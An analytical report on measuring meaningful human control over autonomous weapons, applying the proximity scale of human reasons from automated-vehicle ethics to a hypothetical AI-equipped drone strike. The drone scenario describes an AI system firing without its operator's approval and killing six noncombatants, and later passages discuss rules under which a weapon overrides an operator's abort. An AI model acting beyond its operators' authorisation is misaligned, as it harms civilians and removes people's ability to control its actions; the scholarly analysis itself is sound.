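# Measuring meaningful human control over autonomous weapons by how close people stand to the outcome

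## Human control of autonomous weapons and the problem of measuring it

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. This wording follows a 2012 directive from the United States Department of Defense. When the department revised the directive in 2023, it changed the definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A UN group of governmental experts did not agree on its own text until 4 September 2026. That text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life and without intervention by an operator.

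Both texts define an autonomous weapon by what it can do, regardless of what its owners let it do. A weapon can therefore count as autonomous even while a person watches it, ready to stop it. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the UN text requires only that the components operate together, so the "weapon" may be a shifting network in which one sensor finds the target today and a different one tomorrow. Measuring how far a person stands from what the weapon does therefore requires first deciding which components are part of the weapon.

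Military writers often sort weapons by where a person stands relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not fire until a person commands it. The Reaper drone works this way. The UK government told Parliament in 2012, in an answer reprinted in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), that all use of the Reaper's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. With a human on the loop, the weapon can complete the cycle alone while a person supervises and can step in. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones in these terms, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). With a human off the loop, no one can guide or override the weapon after deployment. Russia's V2U, a drone that loiters over an area until it finds something to strike, reportedly fits this category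 because it can complete an attack with no operator and no radio link. Israel's Harpy could already detect and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s.

These labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Anduril's Altius drone was marketed as having a human on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still approve or abort each attack, which puts a human in the loop. STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2, says a human operator fully carries out the drone's precision strikes. Some analysts nevertheless concluded that it had been fully autonomous in Libya, based on reports that it was used there without a data link to any operator. STM disputes this. Even a correct label doesn't show whether the person in or on the loop understood what was happening.

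### Article 36 and "meaningful" control

In April 2013 Article 36, a British group that works on legal and policy controls on weapons, challenged UK policy. A minister had promised Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". According to a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, however, it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on data from its own sensors, and this would be legal if the controlling system demonstrably applied the laws of war. Article 36 answered that nobody envisaged a weapon for which no human set any mission parameters, and that setting parameters was clearly not sufficient control. On that reading, a promise of "human control" alone ruled out almost nothing. Two months later, in the Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister gave much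 the same reassurance, conceding that some defensive systems could run in automatic mode but adding that a person always set the parameters of that mode.

What the group wanted was meaningful human control over individual attacks, and it named three things this requires:

- **Information.** The operator and the people planning the attack need to know enough about the target area, why a particular object has come up as a target, what the mission is for, and what effects the weapon will have there, immediately and later.
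- **Action.** A human operator has to start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to answer for its outcome.

The group offered these as a minimum for each attack. In its view, one attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

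The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit Article 36 with first using the phrase and describe it as a major theme of UN talks by May 2014. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, attribute its success partly to the plain word "control" and partly to its allowing some autonomy, which a ban would not. Some of its vagueness was deliberate. Heather Roff, who developed the idea with Richard Moyes of Article 36, recalled in *Magnifying human confusion* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, 2024) that Moyes privately called it a political concept, meant to get states to the negotiating table.

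That openness made the term ambiguous. As early as 2014, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so the term could mean control over the attack, the whole weapon, or only its critical functions. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". But in November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was still using the original term in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), which urged governments to act without delay if "meaningful human control" is to survive.

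### Why a person in the chain was not enough

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Moyes for delegates in Geneva, sets out the two premises behind the demand for meaningful human control. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a human who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without any real awareness of what is going on, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. The second premise defeats the loop scheme, which counts that person as in the loop.

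*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes several ways a person involved in the process can lack meaningful control. The person may influence one part of the process when another part matters more morally. They may have too little information or no real options. Even with enough information and real options, they may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances, or may misunderstand what the system can do.

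Horowitz and Scharre argue that a person can have meaningful control without seeing the target. Their example is a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, with perhaps seconds to decide and only sensors and computer processors to rely on. Roff goes further, arguing that nobody has ever had complete physical control over a weapon after releasing it, even a longbow or a sling, and that a rule based on who pulls the trigger would favour an unguided mortar over a more accurate system that might do less harm. For Roff, control depends on the processes and rules that people build around the weapon. This is a good argument against a rule based on who pulls the trigger, but it is less helpful for deciding which processes and rules are enough, and the minister who spoke of setting parameters could have used the same argument.

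Much of the worry is about a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Horowitz and Scharre, who call it an accountability gap, imagine a weapon that meets every requirement of the laws of war when it works, but then malfunctions and strikes the wrong targets. People developed, tested, manufactured and deployed the weapon, but the person in charge of it chose none of the targets it hit.

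Writers define a responsibility gap more or less strictly. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines it as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible, while Abbink and colleagues define it as one in which attributing responsibility to humans is inherently difficult. The difference matters for measurement. A better account of who decided what might help if investigators only cannot work out who is responsible, but not if nobody is. Appointing someone to take the blame does not help either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Punishing an overseer who lacked these would be unfair and hard to defend before a tribunal.

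### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, both philosophers at Delft, asked what control must be like to prevent such gaps. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allowed the mechanism to include machines. From each of the theory's two requirements, they then derived a condition that any system under meaningful human control must satisfy.

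Tracking is the condition that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently to match. One example of failure is a program trained to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon that identified combatants by some feature of the background would have the same defect, and trials held against similar backgrounds would not reveal it.

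Tracing is the condition that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. The standard example is a drunk driver who causes a crash. The driver may be too drunk to act responsibly at the time, but their responsibility traces back to when they were sober and chose to drink, knowing they would drive afterwards. With a machine, someone else, such as a designer, may have made the earlier choice.

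The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends harm, and the two groups have both kinds of understanding between them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still count this as a responsibility gap because no single person has both.

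Passing both tests does not make an attack right. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful strike, whether because of that or in spite of it, has meaningful control and is culpable. The two philosophers judged that a robotic weapon free to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control. They based this on what robots could do in 2018 and allowed that later weapons might pass.

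They also left open whose reasons a system must track. They write that a weapon may sometimes fail to follow its operator and still be under control if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers.

### Whose decisions, and how near

The people who influence a single strike do so at different times, over a period of years. Legislators and the states that negotiate treaties decide which weapons and attacks are lawful. Designers choose the training data, the target categories and what the operator's display shows. Weapon reviewers check whether armed forces could use a new weapon lawfully, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. The British group Article 36 takes its name from this provision. The UK conducts these reviews but does not publish them. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, where,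 and for how long. Operators, if there are any, confirm a target or call off the attack. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to every stage from design and testing to use.

Scholars disagree about how late in this sequence a human decision must come. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that an operator has to make a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Roorda thinks it can be enough that commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deployed the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss Roorda's argument at length, agree with the principle. They argue that control in the morally relevant sense does not require a person who is close in space and time or whose act is the proximate cause. But they disagree with Roorda about practice, because a commander can follow the procedure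 exactly and still not understand the weapon.

Roff and Moyes take a middle position. They want designers to build for human control, but they deny that an order from the strategic or operational level can replace a human legal judgment on each attack at the tactical level, where the fighting happens. They also say it is an open question how far a human can be from an act, in distance or time, and still control it.

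The measuring problem is whether control depends on how near a human decision is to the outcome, and in what sense of "near". A hypothetical case from Just Security, written to test the Pentagon's definition of a target group, helps distinguish the senses. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the swarm might now search for them one by one.

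The commander gave the order minutes before the explosion and as far from it as the drones had flown. The causal steps between the order and the explosion include the launch, the search and the match between a sensor reading and a target category. Distance is harder to state in terms of reasons, because the commander meant to destroy that formation and it is uncertain whether the same reason still covers an attack on a lone tank under some trees. Another measure is how much of the outcome was the commander's doing and how much was that of the designer who fixed what the drones would treat as a tank.

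A person can be close to the outcome by one measure and far from it by another. A designer's choice, made years earlier and on another continent, may do more than anyone else's to determine which vehicle burns. An operator with an abort button but no usable picture of the scene may be seconds away and contribute almost nothing. The proximity scale, which Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio devised with self-driving cars in mind, measures nearness by how closely a person's reasons relate to what the system does.

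## How the proximity scale orders human reasons

In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019, in print 2020) wanted to make the tracking half of the Delft theory usable by engineers. Engineers who must make a system respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people still need to know which reasons and people those are. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worried that designers would choose arbitrarily, and wanted an objective way to compare reasons before anyone decides which should win. They also treated tracking as a matter of degree, whereas the original theory had described an ideal.

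They examined only one kind of machine, the dual-mode car, which either a person or software can drive. They thought much of the argument might well apply to other intelligent machines.

### Where the scale comes from

The proximity scale draws first on traffic psychology. In 1985 John Michon divided driving into three tasks: strategic planning (where to go and by what route), tactical manoeuvring (overtaking, taking an exit) and operational control (steering, braking). The higher tasks coordinate and constrain the lower ones. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use this division to define control. On this definition, a car is under someone's control to the extent that it responds to their plans, manoeuvres or operations. They find the definition too easy to satisfy. Driving software could count as a controller, just like a driver, although only people can answer for a crash. Someone who only chose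 the destination could also count as in control while "holding very loose reins".

Philosophers of action had a richer account of how reasons relate to behaviour. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that intentions matter mainly because they make sense of what people do, and that physical causes can better explain the movements themselves. Later writers sorted intentions by how soon the intended action is to happen. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, describes a "present-directed intention", such as the intention to start one's car now. Alfred Mele called these intentions proximal and intentions for later actions distal. Distal intentions usually belong to larger plans. People tend not to reconsider them, adjust their other intentions to be consistent with them, and use them to coordinate with each other. Michon's operational tasks correspond to proximal intentions and his strategic tasks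 to distal ones.

Michon's model mostly concerns one driver's thinking. Joseph Raz argued in 1975 that rules and norms are also reasons for action, because they structure more immediate intentions much as plans do. If Raz's argument is added to the model, a speed limit can go on the same scale as the driver's intention to brake, but further from the outcome.

The last ingredient is the "accordion effect", which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio credit to Donald Davidson. They take it to mean that one can explain the same action by a narrow or a wide set of nested reasons. The original effect concerns consequences. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, traces the name to an essay that Joel Feinberg published in 1965. If Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies, one can say that Peter startled Paul or that Peter killed him. Feinberg and Davidson thus extend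 the description of an action to include its effects, while Mecacci and Santoni de Sio trace behaviour back to the reasons behind it. The scale still works, since it needs only the idea of nested reasons, but measuring how far a person stands from a death would require Feinberg's version.

### Time and complexity

The scale orders human reasons by "how closely they influence a system's behaviour". This depends partly on time. An intention to brake comes just before the car slows, whereas a plan to drive home covers the whole trip.

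Proximal and distal reasons also differ in complexity. A proximal reason explains a small piece of behaviour in detail and usually doesn't break down into simpler reasons, whereas a distal reason breaks down into many. For example, driving home means taking a certain road, which means braking, turning right at the crossroads and accelerating again. The plan to go home affects the wheels only through these smaller intentions.

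A person with a plan need not have intentions about the smaller steps that carry it out. Someone who takes a bus home has no view on when it should change lanes, and couldn't act on one. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, add that there are more ways to carry out a distal reason than a proximal one, which gives the machine more freedom but need not reduce the person's control.

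The scale is continuous. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mark off a few classes of reason because classes make it easier to match reasons to people, and they accept that other uses may need more or fewer. For a car, the order looks roughly like this:

| Reason, from distal to proximal | Example | Michon's task | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms and values | A legal duty to help crash victims | None | Legislators, society |
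| Plans | Driving home | Strategic | Drivers, passengers |
| Manoeuvres | Taking the next exit | Tactical | Drivers |
| Immediate intentions | Steering right | Operational | Drivers |

Governments appear at the distal end because they act through laws, which constrain everyone else's plans and intentions. Companies and whole societies can also hold reasons. In *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for the car industry and its regulators, Calvert, Johnsen and George use a later version of the diagram, to which they added designers and policymakers between society and the driver.

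These are only the typical holders of each kind of reason. A driver may steer right because she intends to leave the motorway, wants to go home, means to get to bed early, and wants to do well in her job. All four reasons are hers, but each lies at a different distance from the turn of the wheel, so a person has no single position on the scale.

The scale depends only on the order of the reasons. In ordinary action, a proximal intention comes with the act or just before it, but with a remote machine it may come much earlier. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine someone on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars away from a crater. The vehicle responds after around 14 minutes. The delay also puts the plan for the day's drive 14 minutes further from the response, so the intention to steer is still the closer one.

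### What the scale measures

The scale measures the distance between a reason and a piece of behaviour, not a person's physical distance from the machine or from anyone it might hurt. The person steering the vehicle on Mars is millions of kilometres away from it but has a proximal reason. A passenger dozing in the front seat of an automated car, who wants only to get home, has a distal reason, and a pedestrian in front of the car would not change that.

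The distance reflects more than causal connection. Mecacci and colleagues explain that a reason's influence also depends on how directly it makes the behaviour understandable. They say a designer might meet the criteria for control rather well while having only a very loose causal connection to anything the system does on a given day. They call proximity an abstract and "fairly normative" unit of measurement.

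The proximity scale is also vague, because time and complexity can order reasons differently and the 2019 paper has no formula for combining them. A speed limit may be decades old and is very simple, while a driver's plan to get round a slow lorry is seconds old and fairly intricate. The limit is more distal by age but arguably less distal by complexity. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would presumably call the limit more distal because it affects the car through the driver's intentions. If so, the order depends mostly on which reasons act through which others, and time and complexity are rough signs of that.

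Veluwenkamp notes that the scale has no exact definition and objects, more fundamentally, that the intentions, plans and norms on it are not, strictly speaking, reasons. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, what moves someone to act, from a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of acting. A driver who takes an exit in the false belief that it leads home has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Both kinds occur at every level of the scale, so "proximal" does not mean "motivating". Veluwenkamp still finds the scale very useful but wants engineers to design for normative reasons, both proximal and distal, which would change what a car should do whenever its driver is mistaken.

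### The 2016 Tesla crash

In 2016 a Tesla Model S in autopilot mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and crashed into it, killing the driver. Autopilot was a "level 2" system, meaning it could drive in some conditions, such as on a motorway, but the driver had to stay alert and be ready to take over. Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities and that the driver had not been monitoring it despite several warnings.

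Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had discussed the crash in terms of tracing, asking whether the driver properly understood the car and his own role. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio look at tracking instead. A car like this does well if judged by the driver's proximal reasons alone. It turns when the driver steers, slows when the driver brakes, and gives back control when the driver touches the wheel or pedals. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so by that standard he was in control all along.

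Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that standard suits an old-fashioned car. This driver had two broader reasons. He wanted to hand over the driving, as he showed by leaving the controls alone for a long time, and he wanted to arrive safely. The car let him hand over the driving but could not ensure that he arrived safely. It did not detect the lorry. It also had not detected earlier that he was in no position to step in. If it had, it could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane once he failed to react to its warnings. They call this a control gap because the driver had stopped carrying out his general intentions himself, and Tesla had not designed the car to always carry them out for him.

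They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control, and that more automation can increase control, provided it makes the system respond better to the relevant human reasons. Software that steered more smoothly but still failed to detect lorries would not have increased control. A scheme that sorts machines by whether a person is in, on or off the loop can't account for this, because it is based only on the person's part in the cycle. The conclusion applies only to tracking. More automation may leave fewer people who understand what the car can do, which would weaken tracing.

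### Two rules for choosing between reasons

Once reasons are in order, a designer can write a rule for choosing between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketch one for a highly automated car, with technology that they describe as imaginary but "quite imaginable":

1. Respond to a proximal reason if, and only if, it conflicts with no more distal reason.
2. Of the reasons that rule 1 allows, respond to the most proximal.

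Let the reasons be *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, ordered from most proximal to most distal. Rule 1 allows *r*ᵢ if it conflicts with no *r*ⱼ with *j* > *i*. Rule 2 picks the allowed reason with the lowest number. Rule 1 always allows *r*ₙ because no reason is more distal, so the car always has a reason to act on.

Two short stories illustrate the rules. Lucy is driving home at night in dense fog. She has left the autopilot off because she is a little wary of technology, and the car lets her drive because her choice doesn't conflict with any more distal reason. Then it beeps, cuts the engine and swerves round a wreck in her lane. Lucy intended to keep going straight, but that intention now conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so rule 1 blocks it. Both of these reasons are Lucy's own. If the government had banned manual driving as unsafe, that more distal reason would have stopped her from driving at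 all.

John reaches the same wreck after working late, with the autopilot on. The car steers round the site and starts to pull over. He knows he ought to help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The wheel goes loose, the pedals stop working, and the car pulls over anyway with its hazard lights on. It places an emergency call while a voice orders him to put on his safety vest and help. John's intention to accelerate and his plan to go straight home both conflict with a legal duty to rescue, so Rule 1 blocks them and the car acts on the duty. Unlike Lucy's car, which overruled her for the sake of something she wanted herself, John's car overrules him for the sake of other people.

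Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that this policy seems to favour safety over individual freedom and flexibility, and that it gives priority to society's rules. They offer alternative policies that put some proximal reasons ahead of distal ones and so give users more control. They do not advocate cars like John's, and they treat the choice between policies as a normative question on which reasonable people may disagree. The scale therefore orders reasons by distance, and a designer who wants to rank them by importance has to add that ranking separately.

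Rule 1, taken literally, has a flaw that does not appear in either story. Suppose a driver wants to stop for a rest, but stopping conflicts with her plan to be home by nine, and she could keep to that plan only by speeding. The plan blocks the rest stop, and the speed limit blocks the plan. The car then rules out the stop because of a plan it has also rejected, even though the speed limit is no reason against stopping. Starting from the distal end and checking each reason only against those already accepted would fix this.

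The rules also don't settle conflicts between reasons at the same distance. Mecacci and colleagues consider such a case at a zebra crossing, where pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to what the traffic does, and vehicle designers and the road authority are further away. They put pedestrians first and call this "just a normative decision", made because pedestrians are more vulnerable and lose more when they lack control. By default the traffic responds to the pedestrians, and a driver who refuses to stop loses control of the car. A pedestrian who loiters to hold up automated cars loses priority, and the drivers may then honk or steer carefully round, although the cars still won't hit anyone. Mecacci and colleagues want this scheme to favour proximal people as far as possible, to protect their freedom, but it keeps the distal veto of 2019 because the system does not respond to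 any wish that conflicts with a higher level.

*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a Delft dissertation by Suryana (2026), provides some evidence on whether specialists would rank reasons in this way. Suryana asked 18 experts on automated vehicles about a car that is taking a passenger to an important meeting and comes up behind a cyclist moving at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the other lane, which is empty. Under the two rules the car stays behind the cyclist, because the passenger's wish to pass conflicts with the law.

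Only one expert, who had a legal background, said outright that the car should do that. Several said it should overtake, and the experts generally treated obeying the line as a conditional duty and only safety as non-negotiable. Suryana also asked them to rank the passenger's wish to be on time, the cyclist's wish for a safe distance, and the policymaker's wish that everyone keep to their lane. Of the 17 who agreed to rank them, 12 put the cyclist first, five the policymaker and none the passenger. Most who chose the cyclist cited vulnerability. Suryana concludes that priority depends on vulnerability and exposure to risk as well as proximity.

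This is a small group judging one scene, and it counts against the two rules more than against the scale, because the experts were saying whose wishes matter most, which is compatible with any order of distance. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that people's reasons sometimes do not settle what to do, which makes tracking itself harder to achieve. No ranking by distance can solve this problem. The two rules would still produce an answer, but a reason isn't better for being nearer or further away.

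### Whether the machine must recognise reasons

To apply rule 1, something has to recognise reasons and notice when they conflict. In 2019, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discussed what they called an important objection, that this requires a grasp of meaning, which they thought machines might not have in the near future. They replied that the objection misunderstands tracking, because the whole system has to respond to reasons, including its people, roads and laws as well as the car. The people can recognise the reasons, or designers can build in the right response. Mecacci and colleagues repeated the point in 2023, adding that they were not asking for human-level AI, that clever physical constraints could help a great deal, and that AI was improving quickly in any case.

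The white paper by Calvert and colleagues gives the example of a car whose sensors work poorly in low light. If its makers restrict it to daylight, the car does what the reason "don't harm people" requires without recognising anything.

The reply works well for conflicts that a designer can foresee, but less well for John's car, which has to detect that there has been a crash, that someone may need help, and that John is trying to leave. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves say that the kind of automation they want needs systems that can "recognize, navigate and prioritize" reasons.

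Suryana partly addressed this by adding a supervision layer to a car's ordinary planning software. The layer scores the planned path against numerical stand-ins for safety, efficiency and rule-following, and makes the car replan when the path no longer fits them. In simulation, this helped a car handle a fairly simple overtaking scene. But the researchers had chosen the reasons and written the formulas beforehand, so the system didn't have to identify anyone's reasons itself.

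## Applying the scale to a weapon strike

Few publications apply the scale to weapons. Verdiesen's Delft dissertation, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), discusses it in a review of what "control" means in different fields. The Royal Netherlands Army supported the work, and Santoni de Sio was one of the supervisors. Verdiesen credits the scale with widening the idea of control from one operator and one machine to companies, societies and states, but objects that it leaves out the institutions that oversee a weapon and can hold people accountable.

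Verdiesen therefore sorts control into a grid of three layers (the technology, the people who use it, and governance) and three periods (before, during and after deployment). The Dutch armed forces already have instruments for the grid, such as rules of engagement before a mission and a damage assessment after a strike. For an autonomous weapon, the grid has two gaps, both during deployment. No independent body oversees the weapon, and nobody controls the particular actions it takes to reach its goal.

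Verdiesen concludes that requiring meaningful human control is not enough. One argument is that engineers and soldiers usually take control to mean the power to directly cause or prevent an outcome, and nobody has that power over an autonomous weapon after launch. The argument holds only for weapons that no one can stop, and it is weaker against tracking, which doesn't require anyone to step in.

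Other work applies the wider Delft theory to military systems. Verdiesen describes Steven Umbrello's 2021 proposal to examine weapons at two levels, military planning and engineering design. At the design level, Umbrello would check whether a weapon responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people. Kozlovski lists military drones among the theory's applications, but the drone study concerns an unarmed reconnaissance drone and what its operator sees on a screen. It doesn't arrange anyone's reasons in order.

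### A drone that fires without an answer

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, describes a suitable test case in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In the near future, an AI-equipped Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place. It predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds and requests approval from its operators for a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone strikes the vehicle, and six noncombatants die.

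Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because developers built the system and a campaign planner authorised it to strike in remote areas. The article does not use the proximity scale, so the ordering below is this report's own. Some of the reasons in it are guesses, because the scenario does not state them.

The operator had not decided, so their nearest reason was an intention to decide before anything happened. The planner presumably wanted to defeat the enemy forces in the area and chose remote places because few civilians would be there. The developers decided what the drone does when a request gets no answer, and may have wanted to keep it from losing short-lived targets. The states that agreed on the laws of war are furthest from the outcome.

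| Reason, from proximal to distal | Holder | Did the drone respond to it? |
|---|---|---|
| To decide on this request before the drone fires | Operator | No |
| To strike only in remote areas | Planner | Yes, with a second to spare |
| To defeat enemy forces in the area | Planner | Yes, if the strike hit them |
| To keep strikes away from civilians | Planner | No |
| To catch short-lived targets, with or without an answer | Developers | Yes |
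| To spare civilians as the laws of war require | States | Unclear |

Tracking depends on what would have happened if the reasons or the facts had been different, so the answers in the last column need some defence. The drone would presumably have held its fire if the operator had pressed "reject" with three seconds left, and it would have fired if the operator had pressed "approve". It could respond to either answer, but not to the operator's actual doubt. The Tesla in the 2016 crash likewise had no adequate response to a driver who did nothing.

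The drone did track the planner's limit, since it would presumably not have fired if the vehicle had already been among the houses. But the limit also created the deadline. The planner wanted to keep strikes away from homes, and the drone hurried because the vehicle was nearing the first ones. If the forecast was right, the target was about 14 metres from the residential area when the drone engaged it, which is how far a vehicle travels in a second at 50 kilometres an hour. If "engaged" means that the drone launched a missile, the missile probably landed after the vehicle had entered the area.

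The last row is unclear because six deaths alone don't show that the drone failed to respond to the laws of war. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm, but not every attack in which civilians die. A better test is whether the drone would have held its fire if six civilians had been in plain view of its sensors. If it could not tell civilians from fighters, it could not respond to the fact that the legal reason depends on. Someone would then have had to make up for this, for example by confining the drone to places where civilians never go.

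### The missing intention to fire

In an ordinary strike, the most proximal reason is somebody's intention to fire now, but nobody had that intention in this case. The scale orders only human reasons, so it excludes a drone's calculation that its chance to strike is about to pass. This is a form of one of Verdiesen's two gaps, because nobody controlled the particular action that killed six people.

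The developers' choice comes closest to filling the gap, which makes it hard to place on the scale. The table puts the developers slightly closer to the outcome than the states, following SINTEF's white paper on automated vehicles, which puts designers between society and the driver. Their choice was also the earliest apart from the law, perhaps by years. But a distal reason is supposed to affect behaviour through more proximal ones, and the developers' instruction to fire without an answer reached the missile without passing through anyone else's intention. By that test, it was the most proximal human reason in the case.

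An operator's approval can add little. Suppose instead that the operator approves the strike with five seconds left and the same six people die. The first answer in the table changes from "no" to "yes", and somebody now intends to fire, but the strike still fails to fulfil the planner's wish to spare civilians. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns AI agents in general, describes the same pattern: "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails."

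*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) takes a more favourable view of unsupervised weapons. It distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems onto which people offload it, and argues that even an off-the-loop system can extend the will of those who use or deploy it, in which case it is under meaningful human control. But in a single shot, the drone extended the planner's will to defeat the enemy and acted against the planner's will to spare civilians. There is therefore no single answer to whether it extended the planner's will, and listing the reasons one by one avoids having to give one.

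### When the more distal reason prevails

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sketched two rules for cars: a car should ignore a proximal reason if it conflicts with a more distal one, and then follow the most proximal reason that remains. They did not propose them for weapons, but a weapon is a hard test of the rules.

In Trabucco's scenario, the result depends on whether the planner permitted strikes or ordered them. The planner only authorised strikes in remote areas, so the operator's wish to wait did not conflict with anything the planner said. Unless the developers' wish to catch short-lived targets counts against waiting, the second rule selects the operator's wish, and the drone should have held its fire. If the planner had ordered strikes on every enemy vehicle in a remote area, waiting past the last second would have conflicted with the order. The first rule would then have blocked the wish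 to wait, and the drone would have been right to fire.

Now suppose the vehicle has reached the first houses and the operator, wanting to fire, presses "approve". A rule of engagement, an order from higher command on when its units may use force, forbids strikes in residential areas. The operator's wish to fire is more proximal than the rule of engagement and conflicts with it. The first rule therefore blocks the wish, and the drone does not fire. This protects the people in the houses from an operator who is angry, careless or wrong about where the vehicle is.

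Next, suppose the vehicle is still in open country and the commander plans to destroy it before it reaches the town. The operator notices what looks like a family walking beside the road and presses "reject" to hold fire. The operator's wish to hold fire is more proximal than the commander's plan and conflicts with it, so the first rule blocks the wish and the drone fires.

That result is worse than it may look, because operators only need to call off strikes that someone has planned. Under these rules, the abort button would fail whenever the plan was an order to strike, unless a still more distal reason supported aborting.

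The same rules protect civilians in one case and endanger them in the other because the scale measures how far a reason is from the shot, not whether the reason calls for force or restrains it. This is hard to see in the car examples, where the distal reasons that prevail are Lucy's plan to get home safely and the legal duty to help crash victims. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio could reasonably say that their policy seemed to favour safety. In war, a plan to destroy the enemy is also a distal reason, so a policy of letting distal reasons prevail favours obedience at least as much as safety.

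A defender of the rules can answer that the laws of war are more distal than any commander's plan. These laws require an attacker to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the family is in enough danger, this requirement blocks the plan and the drone holds its fire.

The answer works only if something in the system has established that there are civilians beside the road. In the example, only the operator has noticed them. If the drone's sensors have missed them, the drone detects no conflict between the plan and the law, and it overrules the only person who knows about the civilians. A designer could make the drone treat every rejection as evidence that the law forbids the strike. The operator's wish would then determine whether the drone strikes, although the distal reason would nominally take priority.

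Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for other policies. One that suits weapons better would have the drone fire only if no one, at any distance from the outcome, has a reason against it. This would stop the strike on the houses and the strike near the family. But it would also let one hesitant operator prevent a strike on a convoy that goes on to kill people elsewhere, and it would be a poor rule for a weapon that shoots down incoming rockets.

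It would not clearly have helped in the original scenario either, because the operator had not objected to anything. To stop that strike, a designer would have to count silence as an objection, which amounts to requiring approval. Trabucco accepts that required approval would qualify as meaningful human control but argues that it loses the advantage of autonomy, since human decisions at this stage can be slower and more prone to mistakes. Choosing between these policies requires judging how much worse a wrong strike is than a missed one, which cannot be determined by ordering people by their distance from the outcome.

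### Reasons people have and reasons they ought to have

So far, "reason" has meant a motivating reason, something that a person wants or intends. Veluwenkamp argues for tracking normative reasons, which are the facts themselves. The argument draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory that people who cannot respond to reasons lack control of what they do. A standard example is a drug addict with irresistible cravings. The addict acts on motivating reasons, a desire for the drug and a belief about how to satisfy it, but can't act on the good reasons to stop. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, the addict would be in control.

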